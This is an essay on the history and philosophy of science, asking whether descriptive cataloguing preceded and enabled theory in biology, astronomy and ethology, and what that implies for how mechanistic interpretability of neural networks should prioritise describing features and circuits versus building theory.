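# Did descriptive natural history precede and enable biological theory?

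## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a young field, try to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internal parts and how they interact. They have to decide whether to spend the coming years cataloguing what networks contain or looking for laws. Some who favour cataloguing point to biology. They say that naturalists collected and classified plants and animals for centuries before anyone could explain why living things are as they are, and that the explanation drew on what the naturalists had gathered. If biology developed in that order, the science of neural networks may have to as well.

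Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, made the comparison in a rough note, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021). He wrote that people who look inside a network resemble anatomists performing the first dissections, because they find structure everywhere but do not yet have the principles that organise it. He asked readers to take his analogies with a big grain of salt. Olah and Jermyn later wrote more generally, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, that sciences tend to begin with qualitative findings, such as the discovery of cells, and only afterwards learn what is worth counting.

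The search for laws has its own advocates. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a mathematical theory of how networks learn is already emerging, and they propose to call it learning mechanics. They see learning mechanics as the physics of deep learning and interpretability as its biology, with each helping the other. Two of the largest interpretability teams, however, have turned towards nearer-term problems. At Google DeepMind, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed at decomposing whole models into interpretable components, now gives more weight to work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months. Long-run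 research has to compete with such work for people and money, so the order in which to do it is partly a decision about how to spend a limited budget.

### What researchers find inside a network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. For each input, every neuron takes on a number called its activation. To compute it, the network multiplies the activations of neurons in the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the total (one common choice turns negative totals into zero). Training adjusts the weights. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with each new input.

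As Simon and colleagues point out, researchers who have a copy of the network can record every weight and activation. A naturalist cannot measure a beetle so completely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the situation a "peculiar reversal" of the usual one. A natural scientist observes something and looks for the mathematics that describes it, whereas an interpretability researcher starts with the complete mathematics and must make observations to understand it. Because knowing all the numbers is not enough to understand what they do together, Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend approaching networks as naturalists would.

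Researchers mostly hope to list features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature more formally as a function that assigns a single number to each input, and takes features to correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature. In InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, the paper describes a family of neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Features in language models can be more abstract. *Interpretability through two lenses* (2025), a forum post that argues for a physicist's approach, gives as examples the concept of ducks and the property of being a word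 that ends in "-ing".

A circuit is a group of features, together with the weights connecting them, that carries out part of the network's computation. In the circuit for curve detectors, simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer feed into the full detectors. Olah and colleagues found that the weights from a simple detector to a full detector of the same orientation trace a curve, so the full detector responds most when small pieces of curve appear all along the path of a larger one. Simple detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights and suppress it. A person can follow this explanation of the weights and test it, since anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what editing a weight will do.

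These definitions are provisional. Simon and colleagues list a precise mathematical account of features among the field's open problems, and researchers disagree about where to look for features. Many train a second network to extract directions from the original, on the hypothesis that the original represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, rejects that hypothesis for InceptionV1 and prefers to study a network's own neurons directly. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, have released an atlas of neurons in language models in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Researchers are thus compiling large catalogues before they have agreed on what an entry should be.

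### Natural history, catalogue and theory

Natural history is the practice of collecting, naming, describing, comparing and classifying natural things. The word "history" misleads modern readers because it once meant any kind of inquiry. In *Collecting Nature*, the historian Strasser (2012) notes that natural history, which had that name at least since Pliny the Elder in ancient Rome, did not at first concern change over time. It aimed to give a systematic and static account of nature, or in the words of the anatomist Georges Cuvier, *nommer, classer, décrire* (to name, classify and describe). A botanist who presses an unfamiliar plant, compares it with dried specimens in a museum and names it is doing natural history.

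A catalogue organises the results of such work for others to use. A flora, for example, is a book that describes the plant species of a region in a fixed format, so that others can identify a plant they find. Laboratory work also produces catalogues, and these need not describe whole organisms. Fine, Groh and colleagues (2026), in *Philosophy of Biology*, observe that over the past two decades automated laboratory methods have helped biologists to catalogue many aspects of what genes do in different kinds of cell. They argue that biologists still need theory to cope with the resulting datasets.

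Here, a theory means a set of general claims that explains why the described facts are as they are and predicts facts that nobody has yet described. Natural selection is a theory in this sense. Individuals in a population differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of the inherited differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. These premises imply that populations change, and we can use them to predict, for example, that an insecticide will tend to produce resistant insects wherever a few already carry heritable resistance. A flora, which describes the plants of a region, contains no such premises, so it can be accurate without explaining why an island has certain plants and no others.

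### Why biology has no single sequence of stages

For most of the period in question, biology was not a single science, though people who cite it as a precedent usually speak of it as one that passed through a descriptive stage and then a theoretical one. According to Strasser, writers began to use the word "biology" consistently only around 1800, and it took another half century to become common. Biology became a recognisable discipline in the United States in the late nineteenth century, but in Europe botanists and zoologists mostly kept separate institutions until well into the twentieth. Kimmel (2026), in *The new era of predictive biology*, remarks that even now a biologist might study the herding of elephants or the structure of a molecule in a crystallography room.

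The physician William Harvey published his argument for the circulation of the blood in 1628, more than a century before Carl Linnaeus published the first edition of his classification of nature. A single timeline for biology would therefore put a celebrated experimental explanation before the most celebrated catalogue. But the two men worked on different problems in different traditions, and each problem has its own sequence, so the historical claim has to be tested one problem at a time.

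There is nonetheless a standard story about the life sciences as a whole, which Strasser summarises in order to question it. In this story, students of living nature from ancient Greece to the late Enlightenment named, classified and described, and rarely did experiments. Their work flourished in the Renaissance as travel and printing grew, and came to be based in gardens, herbaria and eventually museums. In the mid-nineteenth century, physiologists and embryologists began to insist on controlled laboratory experiments. After 1900, geneticists, biochemists and crystallographers extended the method until molecular biology triumphed and natural history declined.

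Strasser traces this account to histories that William Coleman and Garland Allen wrote in the 1970s. By then molecular biologists were winning Nobel Prizes almost every year, and naturalists complained bitterly about the attention molecular biology received. He accepts that the account reflects a real growth in the authority of experiment, but argues that collecting never ceased to matter, even in laboratories. A more important weakness for the present question is that the account describes experiment replacing collection, not theory following description. Biologists can experiment at length without a theory, and they can also build a theory largely by comparing specimens. So even if the account were entirely correct, it would not establish that biologists had to describe before they could explain.

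### Four claims that sound like one

Scientists often tell the history in a sentence or two. *Beyond the Blueprint* (2026), a paper on how patterns form in developing organisms, recalls that Enlightenment explorers brought home tens of thousands of specimens, that taxonomy developed to put them in order, and that explaining the origin of all this diversity then required natural selection. It is easy to hear several claims in such a passage, and they need separating:

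- The order claim: description came before theory in time.
- The enabling claim: the theory used the earlier catalogue, and would have been harder to reach or to establish without it.
- The necessity claim: no adequate theory could have come without a cataloguing stage.
- The sequencing advice: a young field should catalogue first and theorise later. (One can also give the reverse advice.)

Description can precede a theory without enabling it. Suppose that botanists complete a flora of a remote island in 1800, and that in 1850 a chemist who has never opened it works out how green plants use light by experimenting on a single species of pondweed in a jar. In this case, the order claim is true but the enabling claim is false.

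Suppose instead that a geographer reads the flora in 1850 and notices that nearly all the island's plants have seeds that float or that birds eat. She concludes that the plants arrived by sea and air from the nearest mainland. This time the enabling claim is true as well. The necessity claim may still be false, because she might have reached the same theory by soaking mainland seeds in salt water and seeing which still sprouted.

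Suppose finally that she could not have, and that only the flora could have led anyone to the answer. Collecting plants for another ten years could still be bad advice. The existing flora may already hold everything a theorist needs, or collecting may have become so easy that ideas are now scarcer than specimens. The second possibility is plausible for neural networks. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts, researchers can no longer inspect the features and circuits of current models by hand, and have automated parts of the work. The advice could also be sound even if the necessity claim is false, provided that cataloguing is the quickest of several routes to the answer.

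### What would count against each claim

The order claim fails for a given theory if someone reached the theory before the relevant catalogue existed. If any earlier description of living things counts as relevant, the claim can hardly fail anywhere in biology, because Aristotle was already classifying animals in the fourth century BCE. On the other hand, nobody can describe anything without some assumption about what is worth describing and where one thing stops and the next begins, so if every such assumption counts as a theory, theory always comes first. To keep the claim testable, the catalogue has to cover the facts that the theory explains, and the theory has to explain something.

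A catalogue counts against the enabling claim if the theory's founders never used it. The evidence for use is what they read, what they recorded in their notebooks, and which facts they relied on in their published arguments. It counts as use whether the catalogue supplied the original idea or only helped later to persuade others. A naturalist's personal experience should not count as use of a catalogue. *Natural history is dying; long live the natural historians* (2026) argues that familiarity with particular organisms helps researchers notice surprising phenomena and plan studies of them, and sometimes supplies data. That is plausible, but a person can be this familiar with a few species in one valley without any organised catalogue.

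The necessity claim is the easiest to refute and the hardest to support. One adequate theory reached without a cataloguing stage would refute it in its general form. Theories that grew out of catalogues, however many there are, would show only that this route works, because there is no record of what would have happened had people tried another. The best available evidence is indirect, such as a comparison of several people who attempted the same theory with access to more or less of the catalogue.

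A catalogue that produced no theory does not refute the necessity claim, because something can be necessary without being sufficient. It does count against the sequencing advice, which implies that cataloguing will be worth the effort. Such catalogues are probably under-represented in the examples people cite, because collections become famous when a famous theory follows them. The advice also assumes that the new field resembles the old one in the respects that mattered, and that its main shortage is of descriptions. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) suggest a different shortage in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They write that as the tools improve, attention is shifting from what researchers can observe inside a model to how those observations support an explanation.

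### Three cases and their dates

Three episodes offer a test, each with its own catalogue and theory. In the study of species, Linnaeus (1707–1778) developed the system of nested ranks that taxonomists still use. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck (1744–1829) proposed a theory that *Population genetics* (2024), a set of lecture notes for physicists, calls the first theory of evolution. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace put forward natural selection in 1858 and 1859, but biologists did not widely accept it until the early to middle twentieth century. In the study of the body, Andreas Vesalius published his illustrated anatomy in 1543 and Harvey his work on the circulation in 1628, but experimental physiology became a central science only in the nineteenth century. The molecular episode was much shorter. The physicist Max Delbrück began studying viruses that infect bacteria in the late 1930s, and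 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger published *What Is Life?* in 1944. In 1953 James Watson, a biologist, and Francis Crick, who had trained as a physicist, proposed the double-helix structure of DNA.

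## The case for describing first

The advice that a science should describe before it explains is older than modern biology. In *Novum Organum* (1620), Francis Bacon, the English philosopher and statesman, complained that thinkers leapt from a few observations to the most general principles, then reasoned from those to more specific conclusions. He wanted them to start from far more facts and move gradually through principles of intermediate generality. To supply those facts, he planned an enormous natural history as the raw material for a new philosophy. He published a list of 130 histories that he hoped others would help to write, on subjects such as winds, comets and metals.

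Bacon wanted facts to be interpreted as well as collected. He compared people who only collect to ants, and people who spin theories out of their own heads to spiders, and recommended the bee, which gathers material and then transforms it. In his worked example, he investigated heat by listing hot things, such as sunlight, similar things that are not hot, such as moonlight, and things that can be more or less hot. Whatever heat is should be present in everything on the first list, absent from everything on the second, and stronger or weaker as the heat varies in the third. He provisionally concluded that heat is a kind of motion.

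Three centuries later, the American philosopher F. S. C. Northrop gave description a fixed place in scientific method. In *The Logic of the Sciences and the Humanities* (1947), he divided inquiry into three stages. Researchers first analyse the problem to find out what sort of facts bear on it. In the second stage, which Northrop called the natural history stage, they observe, describe and classify those facts. They construct a deductive theory only after that, and it may postulate things that nobody can observe. Northrop thought that a field which skipped the natural history stage would produce immature and dogmatic theory, most of it worthless. One plausible reason is that we can check a theory about unobservable things only through its observable consequences, so a theorist who has no orderly record of the facts can postulate almost anything.

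### Psychology and the study of animals

Psychology is a common example of a field that theorised too soon. Bonetto, Guiller and Adam-Troian (2023) argue in *A Lost Idea in Psychology* that psychologists rush to test hypotheses about behaviour that nobody has properly described. In one experiment they criticise, researchers measured how much hot sauce participants gave to someone who had rejected them, and assumed that the amount reflected aggression. Bonetto and colleagues prefer a 1978 study in which observers watched preschool children and noted which behaviours distressed other children. The observers derived three categories of hostile behaviour from these notes, and could then count each kind and relate it to the children's family backgrounds.

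Some of their other examples are less convincing. They blame a lack of description for the well-known failure to replicate a finding that people walk more slowly after being prompted to think about old age. But small samples and flexible analysis can produce false results even in a field with excellent descriptions. They also say Leon Festinger got his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, from observing a sect. But his team had already made a prediction and joined the sect to test it.

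A better model may be ethology, the study of animal behaviour with an emphasis on natural conditions. One of its founders, Niko Tinbergen, called its starting point "watching and wondering". He warned in 1963 that contempt for simple observation is a lethal trait in any science (quoted in Janmaat, 2019, *What animals do not do or fail to find*). Janmaat, who studies wild primates, gives a practical reason to agree. If a researcher plays a recorded alarm call to a monkey and the monkey does nothing, the species may not respond to such calls, or the loudspeaker may have distorted the sound. To tell which explanation is right, the researcher must know how the monkeys react to real calls.

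Konrad Lorenz, the Austrian zoologist who founded ethology with Tinbergen, went further and held that researchers must first collect observations as broadly as they can, then compare and sort them, and only then formulate laws. He also thought observation had to come before experiment, because an experimenter needs to know the natural units of a behaviour before taking it apart. When an egg rolls out of a greylag goose's nest, for example, the goose reaches out and draws it back with her bill, nudging it from side to side to keep it on course. In a study published in 1938, Lorenz and Tinbergen found that if they took the egg away halfway through, the goose kept drawing her bill inwards but stopped making the sideways corrections. They could design this test because they had already watched enough geese to suspect that the movement had two components.

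Decades later, in *The fashionable fallacy of dispensing with description* (1973), Lorenz still complained that scientists were neglecting this work. But he had overstated his case in 1950, when he claimed that science begins with "pure observation, totally devoid of any preconceived theory". As Beer (1964) points out in *Ethology*, the psychologist Daniel Lehrman soon accused Lorenz of picking examples to suit a principle he already held. Tinbergen was more candid about relying on intuition. *Working across species down on the farm*, a history of research on animal psychology, reproduces his remarks at a 1955 conference, where he admitted that when he saw his sticklebacks attack one another, he attacked with them. He had once tried to suppress such intuitions as unscientific, but had come to think them indispensable as a source of hypotheses, provided he checked the hypotheses afterwards.

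### What a summary number leaves out

In March 2024, Olah and Jermyn argued for qualitative work in interpretability on the grounds that researchers do not agree on whether to think of a network in terms of features. Ethologists faced less uncertainty about their subject, since they at least knew that they were studying animals that feed, fight and mate.

In a mature science, they argue, researchers usually have a short list of plausible hypotheses. Physicists can design a gravitational-wave experiment to test general relativity against a specific rival by measuring a single quantity on which the two theories disagree. A young science has no such list. A physicist in the 1800s who listed every explanation he could think of for the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear reactions, and no experiment for choosing among the explanations on his list could have supplied the missing one. Researchers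 in a young science must therefore first find out which hypotheses deserve consideration. A single number can help them choose between two hypotheses, but it carries too little information to suggest a third.

Olah and Jermyn illustrate the loss of information with Anscombe's quartet, four small sets of data that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. Each set consists of eleven pairs of numbers, x and y. In all four, the mean of x is 9, the mean of y is about 7.5, the standard deviations are about 3.3 and 2.0, and the correlation between x and y is about 0.82. Even the best-fitting straight line is the same, y = 3 + 0.5x. Yet the graphs look nothing alike:

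- In the first set, the points scatter loosely around the line.
- In the second, they lie on a smooth curve.
- In the third, ten points lie almost exactly on a different straight line, and one point sits far above it.
- In the fourth, ten points share the same value of x, and the eleventh, far to the right, creates the whole correlation by itself.

Anyone who saw the second graph would immediately think of a curve, which the statistics alone give no reason to consider.

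Olah and Jermyn report making a similar mistake. They had tried a new penalty, based on the tanh function, in dictionary learning, the method of training a second network to extract directions from the first. The summary statistics looked promising, and they realised these were misleading only when they inspected individual features. They compare some published interpretability work to cargo-cult science, because the researchers carefully measure a metric without establishing that it tracks the property they are interested in.

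The argument against relying on summary numbers is convincing, but Anscombe's example makes looking at the data directly seem easier than it is. His data have two dimensions, so there is an obvious way to plot them. A layer of a large network may have thousands, and a researcher must choose among many possible ways to picture it. Olah and Jermyn recognise that the field therefore depends on custom visualisations, much as early chemists depended on custom glassware. Designing a visualisation means guessing what will be worth seeing, so looking at rich data still requires assumptions.

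### How to recognise a real pattern

Researchers who rely on what they see need some protection against fooling themselves. Olah and Jermyn propose one, which they call the signal of structure. Sometimes an observation contains a pattern too intricate to be noise, and which neither the instrument nor any other outside source could have produced. The pattern must then reflect something in the object, even if nobody yet understands what. Olah and Jermyn describe this as an informal counterpart to statistical significance that requires no hypothesis beforehand.

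Olah and Jermyn's main example is the discovery of cells. In 1665 the English scientist Robert Hooke published his microscope drawings, including one of a thin slice of cork divided into rows of tiny compartments. A flawed lens can blur an image or add a flare, but it does not produce rows of compartments. They add that the finding would stand even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull objects and never mentioned them. Similarly, they think the weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1 form too elaborate a pattern to be accidental, although people may argue about how to interpret it.

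The test can fail when the structure comes from somewhere else. Saliency maps, for example, are images meant to highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a network's decision. They often look detailed, but much of the detail comes from the original picture, so a striking map may reveal little about the network. A researcher has to rule out other possible sources of the pattern before crediting it to the network.

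Even a successful test shows only that there is something to explain. Hooke had found real structure, but he thought the compartments were channels that carried a plant's sap. He could estimate that a cubic inch of cork held more than a billion of them long before biologists proposed, in the late 1830s, that cells are the units of living things.

### Tycho before Kepler and Newton

Ziming Liu, who studies neural networks much as a physicist would, draws a similar conclusion from the history of astronomy. In the late sixteenth century, Tycho Brahe spent decades measuring the positions of stars and planets more accurately than anyone before him. Johannes Kepler used these measurements to work out that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained Kepler's laws by gravitation. In *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, Liu (2025) places AI largely at Tycho's stage and thinks the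 field's observations are still primitive because most people track only a handful of performance scores. He thinks it is too early to talk about a Newtonian mechanics of AI. Simon and colleagues, who advocate learning mechanics, are evidently more optimistic.

Liu blames the shortage of good observations partly on how researchers publish. A paper that reports a phenomenon without improving performance needs a compelling story. It must either show that the phenomenon occurs in many settings or report something very surprising, such as grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. Liu says he has discarded many phenomena that fascinated him because he could not turn them into papers.

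He proposes that researchers publish partial results, with the raw data and their reasoning, and has begun to do so in blog posts. Ideally, they would use models small enough for anyone to reproduce the experiments on an ordinary processor, and would describe each model from as many angles as possible. One person might report a phenomenon, a second connect it with another, a third unify the two, a fourth supply some theory, and a fifth use the result to improve an algorithm. The proposal is sensible whether or not description must come first, since theorists also benefit from seeing observations that would otherwise go unpublished.

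The astronomical precedent supports only part of Liu's case. Tycho's catalogue enabled Kepler's work. Kepler rejected one promising model of Mars's orbit because it disagreed with Tycho's positions by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. Older observations were too rough to expose such an error. But Tycho already knew which quantities mattered and why greater accuracy would help, because astronomers had been fitting mathematical models to planetary positions since antiquity. Liu's colleagues mostly still have to discover what is worth recording.

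### Kuhn's objection

In *The Route to Normal Science*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn (1962) argues that describers who do not know what to record often produce a morass. He was writing about fields that do not yet have a paradigm, an achievement that a scientific community accepts as the foundation for its further work. He excluded astronomy because its first paradigms date from prehistory. In fields without a paradigm, every fact that might bear on the subject seems equally relevant, so people collect facts almost at random, and mostly the ones that are easiest to get.

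Kuhn's examples include the natural histories that Bacon inspired. These histories list the heat produced by mixing substances, which later proved revealing, alongside the warmth of dung heaps, which long remained too complicated for any theory. They include some effects that nobody can now confirm, and they leave out details that turned out to matter. For example, almost none of the early histories of electricity mention that chaff attracted to a rubbed glass rod touches it and bounces off again, because the bounce seemed mechanical. Later investigators recognised it as electrical repulsion.

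Kuhn thought that even a poor theory could direct research better than none. Some eighteenth-century investigators tried to bottle electricity because they believed it was a fluid, though this belief could scarcely account for the known facts of attraction and repulsion. At least two of them independently arrived at the Leyden jar, a device for storing electric charge. Kuhn doubted that anyone exploring at random would have found it. He could even quote Bacon, who wrote that truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion.

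This is a serious objection, but Kuhn accepted that such fact-gathering had been essential to the origin of many sciences. He complained that the facts by themselves rarely point clearly to a first theory. Defenders of describing first can reply that observers can make their work less random by using better tools, comparing similar cases, and selecting what to study.

Tools help with only part of the problem. A microscope reveals facts that are otherwise hard to get, and so does software that records every activation in a network. But each new tool also makes certain facts easy to collect, and people then collect those. Liu's colleagues track performance scores largely because the field rewards improvements in them, but he can learn little from them about why a network behaves as it does. A complete record of activations has the opposite problem, because it includes everything without showing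 where to look.

Comparison reveals more, which is why Bacon set sunlight beside moonlight. Ethologists also learned a great deal by comparing the same behaviour in related species. In principle, comparison could have shown that the chaff's bounce was not mechanical, since chaff dropped on an unrubbed rod would not have sprung away in the same manner. But someone has to suspect that a difference matters before looking for it, and people who already regarded the bounce as mechanical had no reason to make the comparison.

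Kuhn is partly right about the remaining problem, selection. Liu (2026), in *Physics of AI*, admits that researchers must know what to measure before they can observe a phenomenon, but that what they should measure depends on the phenomenon. He suggests several ways to begin. One is to take a vague idea, such as feature learning, and choose something countable that captures part of it. Another is to reproduce a known phenomenon and watch for others. For example, researchers repeating grokking experiments noticed sudden spikes in the network's error during training, and the spikes became a subject of study. The first method starts from an idea and the second from an earlier discovery, so neither is pure observation.

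Neither, however, requires an explanation of the phenomenon, so Kuhn's objection defeats Lorenz's version of the view but not the more modest ones. Brady argues in *Explanation, Description, and the Meaning of ‛Transformation’ in Taxonomic Evidence* that although all observation involves concepts, these need not come from the theory that will eventually explain what was observed. Northrop had also allowed for guidance by putting the analysis of the problem before natural history. A describer can work with a guess about what belongs together and revise it when the observations do not fit.

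The immunologist Peter Medawar wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1973 that the units of behaviour are not self-evident, and that an observer has to propose them by an "imaginative conjecture" which further observation may or may not uphold. Early ethologists did this when they divided behaviour into appetitive acts, such as searching for food, and consummatory acts, such as eating it. Beer describes these categories as useful pigeonholes at the beginning, but researchers soon found that the difference was one of degree and that some patterns, such as fleeing from a predator, did not fit easily into either.

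## The case for letting theory lead

Charles Darwin thought that "all observation must be for or against some view" to be of any use. He wrote this in *To Henry Fawcett 18 September 1861*, two years after he published *On the Origin of Species*. Fawcett, a Cambridge economist, had defended Darwin's method at a scientific meeting in Manchester, and Darwin was writing to thank him. Edwin Lankester, a professor of natural history, had spoken on the other side. Darwin understood Lankester to regret that Darwin had not published only his facts, and this made him laugh. He recalled that people had once given geologists the same advice, to observe and not theorise, and he agreed with someone's remark that a geologist might then as well go into a gravel pit, count the pebbles and describe their colours.

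Lankester may have said something milder. The *Manchester Guardian* reported only that he thought the facts had a very different value from the hypothesis. But other critics had complained that Darwin's argument was not a proper Baconian induction. Fawcett, in *From Henry Fawcett 16 July 1861*, dismissed this as a stock objection from reviewers who could not answer the argument. He also reported that the philosopher John Stuart Mill considered Darwin's reasoning strictly logical throughout. Mill was more guarded in the 1862 edition of his *System of Logic*. He wrote that the rules of induction are rules of proof, and that Darwin had never claimed to have proved his doctrine, so he needed to satisfy only the rules for framing a hypothesis.

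Mill was judging whether a scientist may publish a hypothesis before proving it, which has little bearing on whether the hypothesis should come before the facts. Darwin did not claim that his own hypothesis had come first, and in *To Henry Fawcett 6 December 1860* he called his line of research "unusually inductive". *Natural classification and the dynamics of science* (Evolving Thoughts, 2010) quotes the geologist John Playfair, who took a more careful position in 1802. He thought that an observer may begin without any hypothesis, but cannot continue for long without seeing some general conclusion, which then directs him to the observations that matter most.

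### Relevant to what?

The philosopher Carl Hempel, in *Scientific Inquiry*, a chapter of his 1966 textbook, turned the joke about the gravel pit into an argument. His target was a view he called narrow inductivism, on which an ideal scientist would proceed in four stages:

1. Record all the facts, without guessing which of them matter.
2. Compare and classify the facts, again without any hypothesis about how they are connected.
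3. Infer general principles from the classified facts.
4. Test these principles by further research.

Hempel replied that nobody could finish the first stage, since the facts include the shape of every grain of sand and every thought that crosses the investigator's mind. Investigators can't limit themselves to the relevant facts until they have said what the facts should be relevant to. Hempel thought that even a well-defined problem was not enough to determine which facts were relevant, although Northrop had assumed that analysing the problem would reveal them.

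His example is the work of Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician at the Vienna General Hospital in the 1840s. In 1846, childbed fever killed 11.4 per cent of the mothers in the hospital's First Maternity Division but only 2.7 per cent in the Second. One explanation was that a priest terrified patients when he walked through the First Division's wards to reach the dying, behind an attendant ringing a bell. Semmelweis tested this by persuading the priest to take another route without the bell, but the deaths continued. He later came to suspect that medical students were carrying matter from corpses on their hands, and ordered them to wash in chlorinated lime. The death rate fell to 1.27 per cent in 1848. Although the problem had stayed the same, each hypothesis made different facts worth collecting, and someone who blamed the priest had no reason to record which students had washed their hands.

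According to Hempel, classification also depends on a hypothesis. Semmelweis could have sorted his patients by age, diet or place of residence and learned nothing about the disease. Sorting them by whether their examiners had contaminated hands helped, but he needed a hypothesis to think of doing so.

Hempel's account also shows how useful descriptions can be to someone who does not yet have the right hypothesis. The death rates of the two divisions gave Semmelweis his problem. He rejected overcrowding as the cause because the Second Division was more crowded. He also noticed that women who gave birth in the street on their way to the hospital died less often than others in the First Division, which seemed inconsistent with an epidemic in the air. Contamination later explained this, because staff rarely examined women who had already given birth when they arrived. The decisive clue came when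 a colleague died after a student's scalpel cut his finger during an autopsy. Semmelweis could recognise his colleague's illness only because he already knew the symptoms of childbed fever.

Facts collected for one purpose can later serve a hypothesis that nobody had thought of at the time. Hempel allowed for this. He observed that social scientists sometimes find that census records lack the variable they need, but he did not conclude that governments should stop taking censuses. People who gather data can try to guess what future hypotheses will require. He insisted only that researchers need tentative hypotheses to direct them.

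Hempel's objection to the third stage is a stronger argument against the hope that a large enough catalogue will produce a theory by itself. Engineers in Galileo's time knew that a suction pump could not raise water more than about 34 feet. Galileo's pupil Torricelli explained the limit by proposing that we live under a sea of air, whose weight pushes the water up the pipe. No list of pumps, however long, contains the concept of a sea of air, and Hempel argued that no mechanical rule could derive it from such a list, so someone had to invent it. This is a good reason to start theorising before a catalogue is complete, but Torricelli still needed to know about the 34-foot limit.

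### How much theory does a describer need?

In his essay *Science*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1962) recalled opening a lecture to physics students in Vienna by telling them to take pencil and paper, observe carefully, and write down what they observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. Popper concluded that observation always requires a chosen object and a point of view. He conceded that collecting beetles can be worthwhile, but not collecting observations in general.

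Popper's deeper argument is that nobody can sort things by similarity without deciding which respects count, because any two things are alike in some respects and different in others. He borrowed an example about puppies that sniffed a lighted cigarette once, ran away, and days later fled from a rolled piece of white paper. The puppies treated the two objects as the same kind of thing, though a person might not. Popper inferred that expectations come before the recognition of any pattern. When asked whether the hypothesis or the observation comes first, he answered "an earlier kind of hypothesis", and traced the sequence back to inborn expectations, such as a baby's expectation of food.

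Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, had made a narrower case, about physics, in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). In his example, a visitor to a laboratory sees a physicist watching a spot of light move along a scale. The physicist says he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil, which the visitor cannot understand or check without learning some electrical theory. But Duhem thought physiologists could still report much of what they saw in more or less ordinary language.

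Interpretability researchers make reports of both sorts. They can read a neuron's activation directly, but a feature is often more like electrical resistance. Many researchers extract features by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its designers assumed that activations break down in this way, and the dictionary will contain directions whether or not they were right. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, a paper on what a science of AI should study, that sparse autoencoders can learn different features when researchers change only the random numbers from which training starts. Someone who catalogues these features and forgets the assumption could easily mistake a product of the method for a part of the network.

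These arguments establish that every description rests on assumptions. They do not establish the much stronger claim that a describer needs a developed explanatory theory. A baby can expect food without having a theory of nutrition. Semmelweis did not know that micro-organisms cause infections. He had a rough guess that matter from corpses caused them, and he had to widen it when a patient with a festering cancer turned out to be a source of infection too. If working from a rough guess counts as letting theory lead, then Tinbergen did so too, because he guessed what his sticklebacks were doing and checked afterwards.

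People often move from the weaker claim to the stronger one because they use the word "theory" for both. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, argues that no scientific use of machine learning is free of theory, but explicitly defines the word broadly to include any prior knowledge or conceptualisation of the subject. By this definition, a field guide to birds is full of theory. Andrews's main success story is AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its designers drew on the knowledge that related proteins share an ancestry, but they also relied on enormous databases of protein sequences and on structures that other people had already determined.

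A developed theory can even make observation worse. Popper himself said that most people who dissected the heart before William Harvey observed the wrong things because they saw what they expected to see.

### Concepts borrowed from neuroscience

If description always relies on assumptions, interpretability researchers must have got theirs from somewhere. They often call their field pre-paradigmatic, meaning it does not yet have a paradigm in Kuhn's sense. Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, disagrees in the post *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025). Sharkey argues that the field inherited almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with networks of simple units.

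The inherited concepts include the ideas that a network represents things, that one representation can spread over many neurons, and that several can overlap in the same neurons. Many of the methods are also old. To find out what an artificial neuron responds to, interpretability researchers look for the inputs that activate it most, much as the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with biological neurons in 1959. To test what a component does, they disable it, as neuroscientists do when they cool or burn part of a brain. The standards for a worthwhile result are similar too. Neuroscientists published the discovery of a human neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability researchers later published the discovery of an artificial neuron that responded to Donald Trump.

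If Sharkey is right, Kuhn's warning about people who collect facts at random applies less to interpretability than it seems. But a shared vocabulary does not explain why networks develop the parts they do. Sharkey calls interpretability's inheritance from computational neuroscience unfortunate, because computational neuroscientists have not made a huge amount of progress themselves. He thinks the latest "wave" of interpretability is in crisis, and he traces many of the field's difficulties to the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature. Hu and colleagues point out that neuroscientists have repeatedly struggled with what they may infer from different kinds of observation, and that interpretability researchers still have no general logic for it either. For instance, a researcher may find that a layer contains some information without knowing whether the network uses it.

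As a remedy, Sharkey proposes changing the unit of description. In parameter decomposition, researchers try to split a network's weights into simple components that add up to the original weights, so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. Sharkey treats these components as the network's mechanisms and defines a feature as a property of the input that activates one. This gives theory a more substantial lead, because it would change what goes into the catalogue. But Adam Shai, commenting on the post, showed that he could rewrite much of the argument with activations in place of weights, and asked why the new method was fundamentally different. Sharkey replied that he had not called it a new paradigm, though he expected it to clear up some of the confusion about features.

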